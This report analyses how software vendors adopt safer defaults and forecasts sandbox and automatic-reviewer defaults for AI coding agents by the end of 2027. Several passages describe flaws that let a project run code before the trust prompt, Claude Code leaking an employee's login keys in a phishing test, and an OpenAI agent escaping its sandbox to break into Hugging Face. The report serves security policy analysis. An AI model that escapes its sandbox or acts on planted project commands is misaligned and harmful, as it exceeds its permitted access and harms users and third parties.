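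The agencies rely more on human approval than Anthropic's tester study supports. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) acknowledges part of this problem in its summary of the joint guidance, warning that agents may act faster than people can review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The guidance also recommends a second agent that checks new tasks against policy before they run, much like an automatic reviewer. But the agencies present this as one of several layers and still want a person to approve high-impact actions.

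Within four months of the guidance, Cursor and Anthropic had both gone against it by making automatic review their default. Neither company broke a rule, since the guidance is advice addressed mainly to organisations that deploy agents, and NIST has set no default for agents either. The timing suggests that the guidance had little influence on either decision.

In August 2026, Australia's cybersecurity agency reminded organisations of the guidance after an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system without the user's approval, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). On 20 August the UK's NCSC issued interim advice that gives more attention to sandboxing. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice recommends sandboxes, human oversight and tightly controlled access, and that formal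 guidance will replace it. The NCSC describes levels of isolation, from an agent that shares a machine with other work to one on separate hardware. According to DIGIT, it warns that an agent might escape its sandbox, so organisations should use several layers and keep checking them.

Governments could have more influence through vendors' customers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) lists security questions for organisations to ask AI vendors. A large buyer that won't sign a contract until the sandbox is on by default has more leverage than a reader of the guidance. But the vendor could satisfy that buyer by giving the buyer's administrators a setting, and leave the default unchanged for everyone else.

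### Bills before Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models and their developers, and none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. In that account, none of the three sets rules for a coding tool's default sandbox or permission mode.

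The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, could indirectly affect security defaults by making developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. If an agent with no sandbox broke into another company's server while trying to finish a task, the developer might have to pay for the damage, which would give developers a financial reason to add a sandbox. But the bill would do less about the most obvious accidents coding agents cause, those on their users' own machines, because a user whose files an agent deleted would not be a third party.

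## Which incidents make vendors change their defaults?

Vendors mostly change a default after a problem with their own product. There is little evidence that a rival's incident alone has led a vendor to change one, even where both products had the same weakness. Problems with a vendor's own product don't always prompt a quick change either. AWS adopted a safer default for all new storage almost six years after an enormous data leak, and Cursor still had workspace trust off by default a year after a security company publicised the risk.

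### Public storage buckets

Customers of AWS's storage service, S3, keep their files in containers called buckets. In June 2017 the security company UpGuard found a bucket that exposed personal details of nearly 200 million American voters, according to AWSInsider's *AWS S3 Misconfiguration Leaks Personal Info of Nearly 200 Million Voters* (2017). The data came from a firm working for the Republican National Committee. SecurityWeek lists similar accidents at Viacom, Verizon, Accenture, Booz Allen Hamilton and Dow Jones. Accenture's exposed files included 40,000 unencrypted passwords, Fortune (2018) reported.

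Jeff Barr, AWS's chief evangelist, notes in the company's *Heads-Up* that new S3 buckets have always been private, so AWS could fairly say that customers had made theirs public themselves. But S3 had two separate systems for sharing files, bucket policies and access control lists, and a mistake in either could open a bucket to everyone.

In November 2017 AWS began putting an orange warning label on public buckets in its web console, but the leaks continued. In August 2018 a researcher found that Spyfone, which sells monitoring software to parents, had exposed several terabytes of photos. That November AWS added Block Public Access, a setting that blocks permissions that would make a bucket public.

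Block Public Access was on from the start for buckets that people created in the console, as AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) explains. Buckets that scripts and other programs created didn't get it until AWS changed the default for every new bucket between 5 and 28 April 2023 (AWS, 2023). A customer who wants a public bucket now has to remove the block before granting access.

The safer default reached people using the console 17 months after the voter leak, but took almost six years to reach programs. Programs probably had to wait longer because the change could break old scripts. Someone using the console can see the setting and switch it off, but a script that creates a bucket and then makes it public would start to fail. AWS gave customers nearly four months' notice to check their scripts, and it did not change existing buckets.

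Microsoft's cloud, Azure, worked similarly. New containers were private, but the account that held them let users open them to anonymous visitors. Microsoft first offered an account-wide block as an option, and SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks internet threats, showed administrators how to require it for new accounts. Chakraborti (2023) announced in *Azure Storage updating some default security settings on new accounts* on 17 May 2023 that the block would become the default. The change applied to new accounts created on the Azure website in September 2023 and to those created with scripts and other tools in November.

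Microsoft's announcement came 19 days after AWS finished its rollout and five months after AWS published its plan. Chakraborti cites best practice and a lower risk of stolen data, and mentions neither AWS nor any leak. Still, the timing makes it plausible that Microsoft was following AWS's new default, almost six years after the leak that had embarrassed AWS. Microsoft extended the change from its website to scripts in two months, while AWS took more than four years.

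Google has partly tightened its defaults. *Introducing stronger default Org Policies for our customers* (De Burgh and Kapoor, 2024) announced stricter rules for new business customers, which Google Cloud has enforced for every organisation created since 3 May 2024. One rule disables per-file access lists, and another limits sharing to people in the customer's own organisation. Together they should stop most accidental publishing, because "everyone on the internet" falls outside that organisation. But the rules don't include public access prevention, Google's direct equivalent of AWS's block, which Google Cloud says applies only if someone sets it. Projects that belong to no organisation don't get the new rules.

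### Databases open to the internet

A database usually serves one application, so it rarely needs to accept connections from strangers. Early versions of MongoDB, a popular database, accepted them from anywhere and didn't ask for a password unless the owner had set one up. In 2015, *It's the Data, Stupid!* by the operator of Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, reported that anyone could open nearly 30,000 MongoDB databases, which held 595 terabytes of data in total.

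Roman Shtylman, a user, had reported the unsafe default to MongoDB in February 2012, and the company took more than two years to act. Even then, from version 2.6 to version 3.4, only its official packages for the main families of Linux limited the database to connections from the same machine, according to MongoDB. Other installations still got the open setting. Old copies also stayed in use, and about 40% of the exposed databases were running one very old version.

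At the end of 2016, attackers began logging in to exposed MongoDB databases, wiping them and leaving ransom notes. They hit more than 33,000 within weeks, according to SecurityWeek's *MongoDB Tightens Security Amid New Database Attacks*. The attackers claimed to have kept copies, but Victor Gevers, a researcher who helped victims, found that they had erased the data without copying it.

The first wave of attacks is a much likelier cause of MongoDB's new default than the second, which hit 26,000 databases in under a week around the start of September 2017. SecurityWeek's article presents the change as a response to the second wave, but MongoDB's *Bind to localhost by default* (2017), the company's record of the change, shows that by 17 May a test version already accepted only local connections, however the user had installed it. Ordinary users got the change in version 3.6, which MongoDB expected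 to release that December, according to TNW's *MongoDB 3.6 comes hardened against database ransomware by default* (2017). That was about a year after the attacks began and nearly six years after Shtylman's complaint. Eliot Horowitz, MongoDB's technology chief, admitted that the change wouldn't help someone who turned on network access and still set no password.

In January 2017 the attackers moved on to Elasticsearch, a search engine that companies run on their own servers. Security Affairs reported more than 600 wiped installations out of roughly 35,000 that were reachable from the internet. By 16 January the count was near 3,000, according to IBTimes UK's *MongoDB hackers set sights on ElasticSearch servers with widespread ransomware attacks*. Proper configuration would easily have prevented the losses, according to a notice on the official forum of Elastic, the company that makes the software.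 But Elastic sold passwords and encryption as part of a paid subscription, so users of the free version couldn't just turn them on.

Elastic made those features free in May 2019, ten weeks after AWS released its own version of the software (SiliconANGLE, *AWS launches new Open Distro for Elasticsearch*, 2019). Packt Hub quotes one user who had been close to switching to AWS's version because of the missing features and who credited "the pressure by AWS" for the change. One user's guess isn't strong evidence, and Elastic may have planned the change anyway, since it had published the code for these features the year before. But the user's explanation fits npm's history, where a safer rival mattered more than years of complaints.

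Elastic turned security on by default only in version 8.0, released on 10 February 2022 (Elastic, 2022). The software now creates a unique password and its own encryption certificates when it first starts, though Elastic says upgraded installations keep their existing settings. Elastic's *Getting started with security enabled by default in three easy steps* (2021) explains that the company made the change because it had seen accidental exposure "too many times", often after a quick experiment had grown into a live system that nobody went back to secure.

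Counts in the table start from each vendor's first large incident. Microsoft and Google named no leak of their own, so their counts start from the AWS leak.

| Vendor | Counting from | Safer default for new customers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | June 2017 | April 2023 (November 2018 in the console) | 5 years 10 months |
| Microsoft | June 2017, at AWS | November 2023 | 6 years 5 months |
| Google | June 2017, at AWS | May 2024, in part | 6 years 11 months |
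| MongoDB | Turn of 2016–17 | December 2017 | About 1 year |
| Elastic | January 2017 | February 2022 | 5 years 1 month |

The voter leak was probably not the first from S3, and an earlier starting point would make the first three lags longer.

MongoDB and Elastic are the closest to a fair comparison here, because the same kind of attack hit both within weeks of each other. MongoDB's fix was small, and its Linux packages had already used it for about three years. Elastic had to give up something it sold, then build a way to set up passwords and certificates automatically. It also had MongoDB's example to follow for more than four years before it changed its own defaults. An attack on a vendor's own customers seems to start the work, but how long the work takes depends a lot on what the vendor has to build or give up.

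### VS Code asks about trust

Microsoft's VS Code team, by contrast, acted before any known attack. Opening a project in an editor can run code that the project supplies, such as a build step or a style checker. Dias (2021), writing for the team in *Workspace Trust*, says that nobody had yet exploited this through the editor, thanks to researchers who reported weaknesses first.

The VS Code team had been answering each report with another warning in the feature concerned, which Dias compares to whack-a-mole. Users were getting several slightly different prompts about the same project. In mid-2021 VS Code replaced these prompts with a single one, shown when a user opens a folder, that asks whether they trust its authors. If the user says no, the editor opens the folder in Restricted Mode, which turns off features that could run the project's code.

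The team had first tried a quieter design, which opened every new folder in Restricted Mode and asked about trust only when a feature needed it. Test users ignored the notices, and many then assumed they had broken something and spent their time trying to fix it. So the team settled on a large dialog that was hard to miss.

Microsoft redesigned the trust settings in its other editor, Visual Studio, within weeks. *Improving developer security with Visual Studio 2022* (Microsoft, 2021) cites both VS Code's change and recent malware campaigns against software developers. Vendors rarely cite attacks on an industry, rather than a flaw in their own product, as the reason for a safer setting. In this case, though, Microsoft was copying another of its own products.

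### Cursor leaves it off

Cursor's editor is built from VS Code's code, so it inherited workspace trust, but Cursor ships it switched off. *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)*, published by Oasis Security on 10 September 2025, reported that a stranger's project could therefore include a task that ran automatically, without asking, as soon as a Cursor user opened the folder. VS Code would have run the task only after the user trusted the project.

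Cursor replied that users could turn on workspace trust, and promised updated security guidance. According to SOCRadar, Cursor said it leaves the setting off by default because turning it on disables AI-assisted coding and other main features. Cursor suggested using a basic text editor for suspicious projects.

The default did not change after the guidance appeared. In September 2026 Cursor's documentation still described workspace trust as supported but disabled by default, said that Restricted Mode "breaks AI features", and recommended a basic text editor for untrusted projects. Organisations can make workspace trust compulsory for their staff. By 5 December Cursor's website carried a notice that "Cursor is now Grok Build".

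Cursor's reason is weaker than it looks, because Restricted Mode turns off the AI features only until the user trusts the folder. Theia IDE, another editor with AI features, kept the protection. It disables its AI features in an untrusted folder and restores them without a reload once the user grants trust. With the same protection, Cursor's users would need one extra click per new project, or fewer if they trusted a parent folder.

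A better argument for Cursor is that the dialog may not protect users much. VS Code's critics say people dismiss it without reading it, and the approval figures for coding agents suggest they're right. But a user who opens a stranger's project to look for something suspicious would read the dialog, and that user gets no warning in Cursor.

### Project settings that ran too early

Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder, but between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three ways for a project to run code before the user answered. In the simplest, the project's settings file included a hook, a command that Claude Code runs at a certain moment. Claude Code read the file at startup, before asking the trust question, so a developer who only wanted to review a colleague's change could run an attacker's command without agreeing to anything.

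Anthropic fixed each flaw by making Claude Code ignore the project's own configuration until the user accepts the trust prompt. It advises developers of similar tools to treat opening a project like a request from the internet.

Zed, a newer code editor that also supports AI agents, had a similar weakness. Aaron Portnoy of the security company Mindgard showed that an attacker could use a project's settings to make Zed start programs of their choice. In response, Zed now opens every new project in Restricted Mode, where it doesn't apply the project's settings or start the MCP servers and code-checking programs they list. Swanson (2025) announced the change on 17 December 2025 in *Zed Moves Toward Secure-by-Default*.

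Zed went beyond a patch and changed what every user sees on opening a new project. An indicator in the title bar shows that the project is restricted, and the user clicks it when ready. VS Code's team tried and dropped a similar unobtrusive design in 2021. Swanson expects little friction, but if Zed's users behave like VS Code's testers, some will think the editor is broken and be tempted to use the option that trusts every project automatically.

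Cursor's command-line agent, which unlike the desktop editor asks users whether they trust a project, had the same weakness. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that Manifold Security found it in a feature that gives the agent a separate copy of the project to work in. While preparing the copy, Cursor ran a setup command from the project's files before asking the user anything, and ran it outside the sandbox even when the user had turned the sandbox on.

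Manifold reported the problem to Cursor on 20 July 2026. Three days later, Cursor released a version that ran the setup command only after the user accepted the trust prompt. Cursor then closed the report as having no security impact, partly because an attack required the user to open a malicious project, and published no advisory. Manifold replied that the product is meant for opening other people's projects. When Manifold published its findings on 10 August, the setup command still ran outside the sandbox.

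After reports about their own products, Anthropic, Zed and Cursor's command-line team each arrived at the same fix that VS Code's team had reached in 2021. Swanson credits the Mindgard reports and doesn't mention Cursor, whose default Oasis had publicised three months earlier. Cursor also didn't apply the lesson from one of its own features to another. In 2025 it patched a flaw that let a file in a project start an attacker's program, and five months later it released the feature with the new flaw.

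This record may understate how often vendors learn from each other's incidents. A company that read about a rival's flaw and quietly removed the same one would have no reason to announce it, so the reported flaws come from vendors that hadn't done so. Still, Plaskett found that a flaw in one coding agent often turned up in another, which would be unlikely if vendors routinely checked their own products for flaws reported in their rivals'.

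Something a user has approved can also become malicious later. Check Point Research reported a flaw of this kind to Cursor in July 2025. After a user approved an outside tool once, an attacker could change what the approval ran without Cursor asking the user again. According to Tenable, nobody had exploited this flaw, or another serious one in Cursor from the same month, before researchers disclosed them. Workspace trust has a milder form of the same problem. VS Code and Zed remember a trusted folder, so a project that becomes malicious later is still trusted. npm 12 is stricter, because approval of an install script covers only one exact version.

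### When attackers used the trust dialog

On 20 January 2026, Jamf Threat Labs, part of a company that makes security software for Apple devices, reported that attackers were using VS Code's automatic tasks against developers. The attackers often posed as recruiters and sent a project as a job test. VS Code asked the victim whether to trust the project's authors, and if the victim agreed, a task fetched and ran the attackers' program in the background. The program kept running after the victim closed the editor.

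Workspace trust was on and worked as designed. Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (2026) summarises an online discussion in which Daniel Imms of the VS Code team argued that at some point users are responsible for what they say they trust. Others replied that the warning reads like boilerplate, and one longtime user didn't know what Restricted Mode meant. A job applicant has an unusually strong reason to click yes, since refusing might mean failing the test.

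Imms also said that the team planned to change the default for automatic tasks in version 1.109, the next step beyond a trust question. He thought it highly unlikely that VS Code would ever open everything in Restricted Mode, as Zed had begun doing a month earlier. But he suggested using that mode, without asking the user, for certain risky places such as the temporary files folder. He also mentioned an early sandbox that users of VS Code's test version could switch on.

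| Event | Product | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' reports before mid-2021 | VS Code | New default: a trust question for each new folder |
| Oasis disclosure, September 2025 | Cursor editor | Guidance only, with the default unchanged a year later |
| Three reports, mid-2025 to January 2026 | Claude Code | Patches: project settings wait for trust |
| Mindgard reports, 2025 | Zed | New default: Restricted Mode |
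| Attacks on job seekers, January 2026 | VS Code | Planned new default for automatic tasks, plus an optional sandbox |
| Manifold report, July 2026 | Cursor command line | Patch in three days, no advisory |

In most of these cases researchers found the problem before any known victim did. Vendors patched quickly, but changing a default was a bigger decision. The VS Code team could change its default after the attacks because the automatic task was a narrow feature that most projects didn't need, whereas Cursor believed workspace trust would take away the features its users had come for.

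Koi's reports about package managers came close to a controlled test, because several vendors learned of related flaws at about the same time and none knew of any victims. npm's rivals fixed their flaws quickly, while npm at first called the behaviour intended. As with Cursor, a vendor's reaction depended heavily on whether it thought the user was responsible.

Coding agents also do damage without an attacker, but these accidents seem less likely to make vendors change their defaults. Some users whose files an agent damaged had let it act without asking for approval, and a vendor can blame that choice, much as AWS could blame customers who had opened their own buckets. Each accident also usually hurts one person, while the attackers who wiped MongoDB databases left thousands of victims whom researchers could count publicly.

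In February 2026, Claude Code gave away an employee's login keys in an internal phishing exercise at Anthropic. The company concluded that only limits on file and network access would have helped, but it left the sandbox off when it changed Claude Code's defaults six months later.

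## What does the record predict for agent sandboxes and permissions?

Automatic reviewers will probably become the usual way to approve a coding agent's actions before every major agent turns its sandbox on by default. A reviewer saves users work immediately. A sandbox also reduces prompts, but it can stop a developer's tests from running, and vendors have been slow to impose such problems on users who didn't ask for the change. The evidence for this forecast is thin because it comes from only seven changes, most of them unfinished.

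### Seven changes compared

In the table, lag is the time between the first vendor turning a protection on by default and the last major vendor doing so. Bun's date is uncertain, so the lag for install scripts starts with pnpm.

| Change | First available | First on by default | Last major vendor | Lag | Trigger | Work for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked install scripts | npm's all-or-nothing setting, by 2016 | Bun, before January 2025 | npm, July 2026 | 18 months | Worms and safer rivals | Adds approvals |
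| Release cooldown | pnpm and Yarn, September 2025 | pnpm, April 2026 | npm, not by October 2026 | 6 months so far | Hijacked packages | Adds delays |
| Blocked public storage | AWS, November 2018 | AWS, April 2023 (2018 in the console) | Google, May 2024, in part | 12 months | Data leaks | Adds a step before publishing files |
| Stricter cookies | Each site's own label, before 2019 | Chrome, 2020 | Firefox, left off | Open | A Google engineer's proposal | Adds work for site owners |
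| Workspace trust | VS Code, mid-2021 | VS Code, mid-2021 | Cursor's editor, not by September 2026 | 5 years so far | Researchers' reports | Adds a click per project |
| Agent sandbox | Codex, April 2025 | Codex, August 2025 | Claude Code and Copilot, not by October 2026 | 13 months so far | None named | Removes prompts, breaks some commands |
| Automatic reviewer | Claude Code, March 2026 | Cursor, May 2026 | Copilot, not by October 2026 | 5 months so far | Approval fatigue | Removes prompts |

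Only the install-script change has reached every major rival. Google adopted part of AWS's storage default, and each of the other five changes is still missing from at least one major vendor's products. Averaging only the completed lags would therefore greatly underestimate how long adoption takes. The five-year lag for workspace trust is an overestimate, because VS Code added the feature before Cursor existed.

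### Eighteen months and five months

pnpm blocked install scripts by default on 7 January 2025. npm did so on 8 July 2026, which was 547 days, or 18 months, later. pnpm offered a release cooldown in September 2025 and npm offered one in February 2026, five months later. It is tempting to conclude that npm had learned to move more than three times as fast, but the 18 months separate two defaults and the five months separate two options. Six months after pnpm turned its cooldown on by default, npm still hadn't done the same.

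Offering a security option early doesn't mean the default will soon change. npm already had a setting that disabled all install scripts in 2016, ten years before it changed the default.

Coding agents follow the same split. All four main products now offer both a sandbox and an automatic reviewer. Copilot was the last to add a reviewer, called assisted permissions, which GitHub (2026) declared generally available on 26 October, seven months after Anthropic first released auto mode. When Copilot asks to run a command, reach a file path or open a web address, a model evaluates the request and either lets it go ahead, if it is clearly safe, or leaves the decision to the user. But the user has to select this mode, unless an employer's administrator has made it the starting mode.

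### Four explanations

How much each change breaks explains much of the pattern in the table. Opt-in cooldowns break nothing, and they spread within months. AWS protected buckets created in its console more than four years before it protected buckets created by scripts, because the new default could make old scripts fail.

Breakage probably matters for sandboxes too. *Claude Code Sandbox* (Emanuel, 2026) explains why the software firm makandra loosens Anthropic's sandbox. Claude Code needs Unix sockets, which programs on the same computer use to talk to each other, to run the firm's tests inside the sandbox. The sandbox's helper program can't allow only some sockets, so makandra lets sandboxed commands use every Unix socket on the machine.

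Other sandbox users besides makandra have reported problems. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 68 people who use coding agents, 33 of whom had run one in a sandbox. Of those 33, eight had trouble with network connections, eight with setting up their tools and logins again, and seven with sharing files. Nine of the 26 who currently used a sandbox reported no significant difficulty. Prasakis recruited people through personal and university contacts and calls the results anecdotal. The questions also covered every kind of sandbox, including virtual machines that start without the user's own tools, so the built-in sandboxes may cause fewer of these problems.

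Breakage can't explain why vendors that faced the same breakage made different choices. pnpm and npm install the same packages, and Codex and Claude Code run the same compilers and test suites. Breakage also predicts the wrong outcome for Chrome, because Google went first with its cookie rule even though the rule could break websites whose owners had done nothing.

The idea that defaults spread when they save users effort best fits automatic reviewers. Three vendors released one within weeks of each other, and two soon made theirs the default. But blocking install scripts spread to every major JavaScript package manager even though it gave developers a new list of approvals to maintain. Sandboxes fit the idea even less well. Anthropic promised "drastically fewer permission prompts" when it launched Claude Code's sandbox, but a year later the sandbox was still off by default. One reason may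 be that users notice immediately when a sandbox makes a test run fail, but don't notice the prompts it prevents.

A rival's example helps to explain npm's change, and perhaps Microsoft's stricter storage default seven months after AWS's. pnpm's maintainer said that Bun had left him no choice. But a rival's example can't explain why the first vendor moves, and several vendors didn't follow an example they could see. Mozilla had implemented Chrome's cookie rule but left it off. Cursor built its editor from VS Code and switched off its trust prompt. Anthropic and GitHub haven't followed Codex's example, which they have had for over a year.

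The number of existing users explains which vendors tend to adopt a safer default last, though there are exceptions. OpenAI turned on Codex's sandbox while the product was new, but npm and Copilot already had years of users. AWS, GitHub and Yarn also acted as though existing users matter, limiting a new default to new buckets, customers or projects. However, Chrome had more users than any rival browser when it changed its cookie rule, and VS Code was already widely used when it began asking about trust. In August 2026, Anthropic also moved existing subscribers who had never chosen a starting mode to auto mode, which gave them fewer prompts to answer.

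Effort and existing users explain the cases better when considered together. A vendor with many users changes a default quickly if the change gives those users less to do on the first day. If it gives them more to do, the vendor tends to wait until attackers have hurt its own customers and a rival has already dealt with the complaints. This describes npm and the automatic reviewers, but AWS had no rival to follow when it blocked public storage, and Google had neither a rival nor an attack to prompt the cookie rule.

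### Home routers, 2003 to 2018

These seven cases are a biased sample, because each could be dated only after at least one vendor had acted. A 2019 study by the Cyber Independent Testing Lab, a non-profit that tests software, avoids this problem. It examined the software built into home routers and similar devices, whether or not anyone had improved it. The study covered 18 vendors, including ASUS, D-Link and NETGEAR, and more than 6,000 versions of their software from 2003 to 2018, according to TechRadar. It included more than three million individual programs, according to Computerworld's *IoT vendors ignore basic security best practices, research finds* (2019).

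The lab looked for protections that make a flaw harder to exploit, such as placing a program at memory addresses an attacker can't predict. Manufacturers can add most of these by changing options in the tools that build the software. Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Security of IoT Devices* (2019) reproduces the lab's main findings. On average, an update was more likely to remove such protections than add them, and no vendor showed a positive trend in 15 years.

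This counts against the breakage and effort explanations, which would have predicted quick adoption because the protections broke little and required nothing from device owners. Device makers lacked pressure to add the protections, since shoppers can't see whether a router's software has them and no manufacturer was advertising them. Developers, by contrast, can see whether an agent's sandbox is on, and reviewers compare the products.

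The lab's results are therefore a better guide to an agent's less visible settings, such as which files a sandboxed command may read. The results cover only one kind of protection, and routers may have become safer in other ways.

Boing Boing's *Assessing the security of devices by measuring how many difficult things* (2019) quotes the lab's one reason for optimism. Many vendors shipped identical programs, so a single correction in a shared build tool could reach all of them. Microsoft's MXC offers a similar opportunity for agents, if Microsoft ships a strict recommended policy with it.

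### Predictions for the end of 2027

Each prediction in the table is for 31 December 2027 and assumes a new individual user with default settings. Where a row is about what the sandbox allows, it assumes the user has turned the sandbox on and changed nothing else. Anyone can check most of the predictions with a fresh installation. The probabilities are rough judgements.

| Prediction | Probability | False if |
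|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's sandbox is on by default on macOS | 45% | Commands still run outside a sandbox |
| Copilot's sandbox is on by default in the command-line version | 30% | The user still has to enable it |
| Codex and Claude Code still stop sandboxed commands from reaching an unknown site without approval | 85% | Either one lets the connection through |
| Copilot's sandbox does the same | 20% | Outbound internet access is still on |
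| Codex or Claude Code stops sandboxed commands from reading login keys in the home directory | 35% | Both still let a command read them |
| Claude Code has a sandbox on Windows that doesn't need WSL2 | 70% | Anthropic still tells Windows users to install WSL2 |
| Codex or Copilot starts users with an automatic reviewer | 75% | Both still send approval requests to the user first |

npm's 18 months give a crude clock for the sandbox. OpenAI had turned on Codex's by 27 August 2025, so a rival that took as long as npm would follow in late February 2027. If the clock starts with Cursor, whose sandbox was on by May 2026, it ends in November 2027. February looks too early. Anthropic's release notes from 30 October to 10 November 2026 include new sandbox rules and permission settings, but no step towards changing the default.

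Anthropic has reasons both for and against turning on Claude Code's sandbox by default. In August, it stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing that the automatic reviewer uses, so it now bears that cost itself. It could save money if a sandbox let routine commands run without a review, although its documentation lists cases in which the reviewer checks sandboxed commands anyway. However, auto mode already removes many of the prompts that users might have turned on the sandbox to avoid. A new user in auto mode would still gain protection from the sandbox, but would see less benefit than a user in Manual mode. The EU's rule on secure defaults, which takes effect on 11 December 2027, slightly raises the odds that the sandbox will be on by default.

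GitHub is likely to take longer. It took about 21 months to go from offering read-only workflow credentials to making them the default, and then only for new customers. At that pace, Copilot's sandbox, which GitHub first offered in June 2026, would be on by default in March 2028. During the preview, members of an organisation couldn't use the sandbox until an owner allowed it, which suggests GitHub is being cautious. Employers can already make the sandbox compulsory, so the customers with the most leverage have less reason to press for a new default. The chance that at least one of the two products changes its default is about 55%. The two outcomes probably depend on each other, since if one company changed its default, the other would have to explain why it hadn't.

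Network limits look stable where they exist. Codex's limit requires users to give approval whenever the agent installs a package, and OpenAI might ease that with a built-in list of package registries, as Cursor has done. Such a list would be consistent with the prediction, because the agent still couldn't reach unknown servers. GitHub left Copilot's sandbox open to the internet so that common tasks would work. A list could keep most of those tasks working, but GitHub has shown no sign of wanting one.

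Limits on reading files are the least likely to become defaults, because vendors have already built them and left them off. In February 2026, according to *Commit graph* (2026), a public copy of Codex's change history, OpenAI added support for restricting a sandboxed command to chosen folders. Full read access remained the default. On Linux and Windows, where the restriction didn't work yet, requests for it returned an error instead of being silently ignored. Anthropic has a setting that blocks sandboxed commands from reading home directories, and on 30 October it added another that stops Claude Code's editing tools from writing outside the project. Users have to turn both on.

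Like router owners, most developers would never notice a change in read limits unless it broke something. The 35% reflects the possibility of a narrow rule that protects only the folders that hold login keys, which would break fewer tools than a limit on all reading outside the project.

Windows is more promising, because the prediction requires only an option, and MXC now supplies most of the code Anthropic would need. Microsoft expects Anthropic to adopt MXC. Anthropic might still decide that too few of its customers need it, or build its own.

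Automatic reviewers are the closest to becoming a common default. Cursor and Anthropic already use them by default, and OpenAI and GitHub could follow without new technology. Copilot's users have more to gain than Codex's, because Codex's sandbox already lets most routine commands run without asking the user. GitHub's reviewer is also cautious and still sends doubtful requests to the user. The most likely obstacle is an accident in which a reviewer approves something destructive on many customers' machines, because vendors mostly change defaults after trouble with their own products.

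The three predictions at 70% or above are a fairer test than the 45% estimate, which no single outcome can refute. If those three estimates are right and the outcomes are independent, there is only about a 13% chance that two or more will fail. If that happens, the account of quick, effort-saving changes is probably wrong.

### Why the forecast could fail

Seven cases are very few for choosing between four explanations, and a determined reader could explain almost any result. The cases also aren't independent, because Microsoft or a company it owns appears in all of them, through npm, Azure, Edge, VS Code or Copilot. Some of what looks like a general pattern may be the habits of one corporate group.

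Coding agents also change far faster than browsers or cloud storage did. Anthropic published seven sets of Claude Code release notes in the twelve days to 10 November 2026. On 6 November it tightened auto mode for people who had turned off usage reporting. For them, when Anthropic's servers can't check an action, Claude Code now asks the user or refuses instead of falling back on a built-in reviewer. Three days later Anthropic loosened a different rule, so that add-ons Claude writes, called mods, now switch on in auto mode without asking, even where an organisation has forbidden commands to retry outside the sandbox. A prediction only about whether the sandbox is on would miss both changes.

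The products may not keep their current names. Cursor's website carries a notice that Cursor is now Grok Build, so none of the predictions depends on Cursor.

Package managers may be the wrong comparison. Their new rules gave developers more to do, whereas a sandbox can reduce interruptions, so Anthropic and GitHub could change their defaults much sooner than npm did. They could also change them later, because npm had no other way to stop an install script from running, while an agent vendor with an automatic reviewer can argue that it has already dealt with the problem. Prasakis's survey suggests that the choice of default matters a lot. Of the 35 respondents who had never used a sandbox, 60% had never considered one, so a new optional setting won't reach them.

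Today's sandboxes may also become inadequate before the end of 2027. Prasakis describes an incident in which an autonomous OpenAI agent exploited a chain of flaws to escape its sandbox and break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. As models get better at this, vendors may have to replace the lightweight sandboxes that all four agents use with virtual machines. A vendor could then turn on today's sandbox by default, as predicted, and still leave its users with too little protection.
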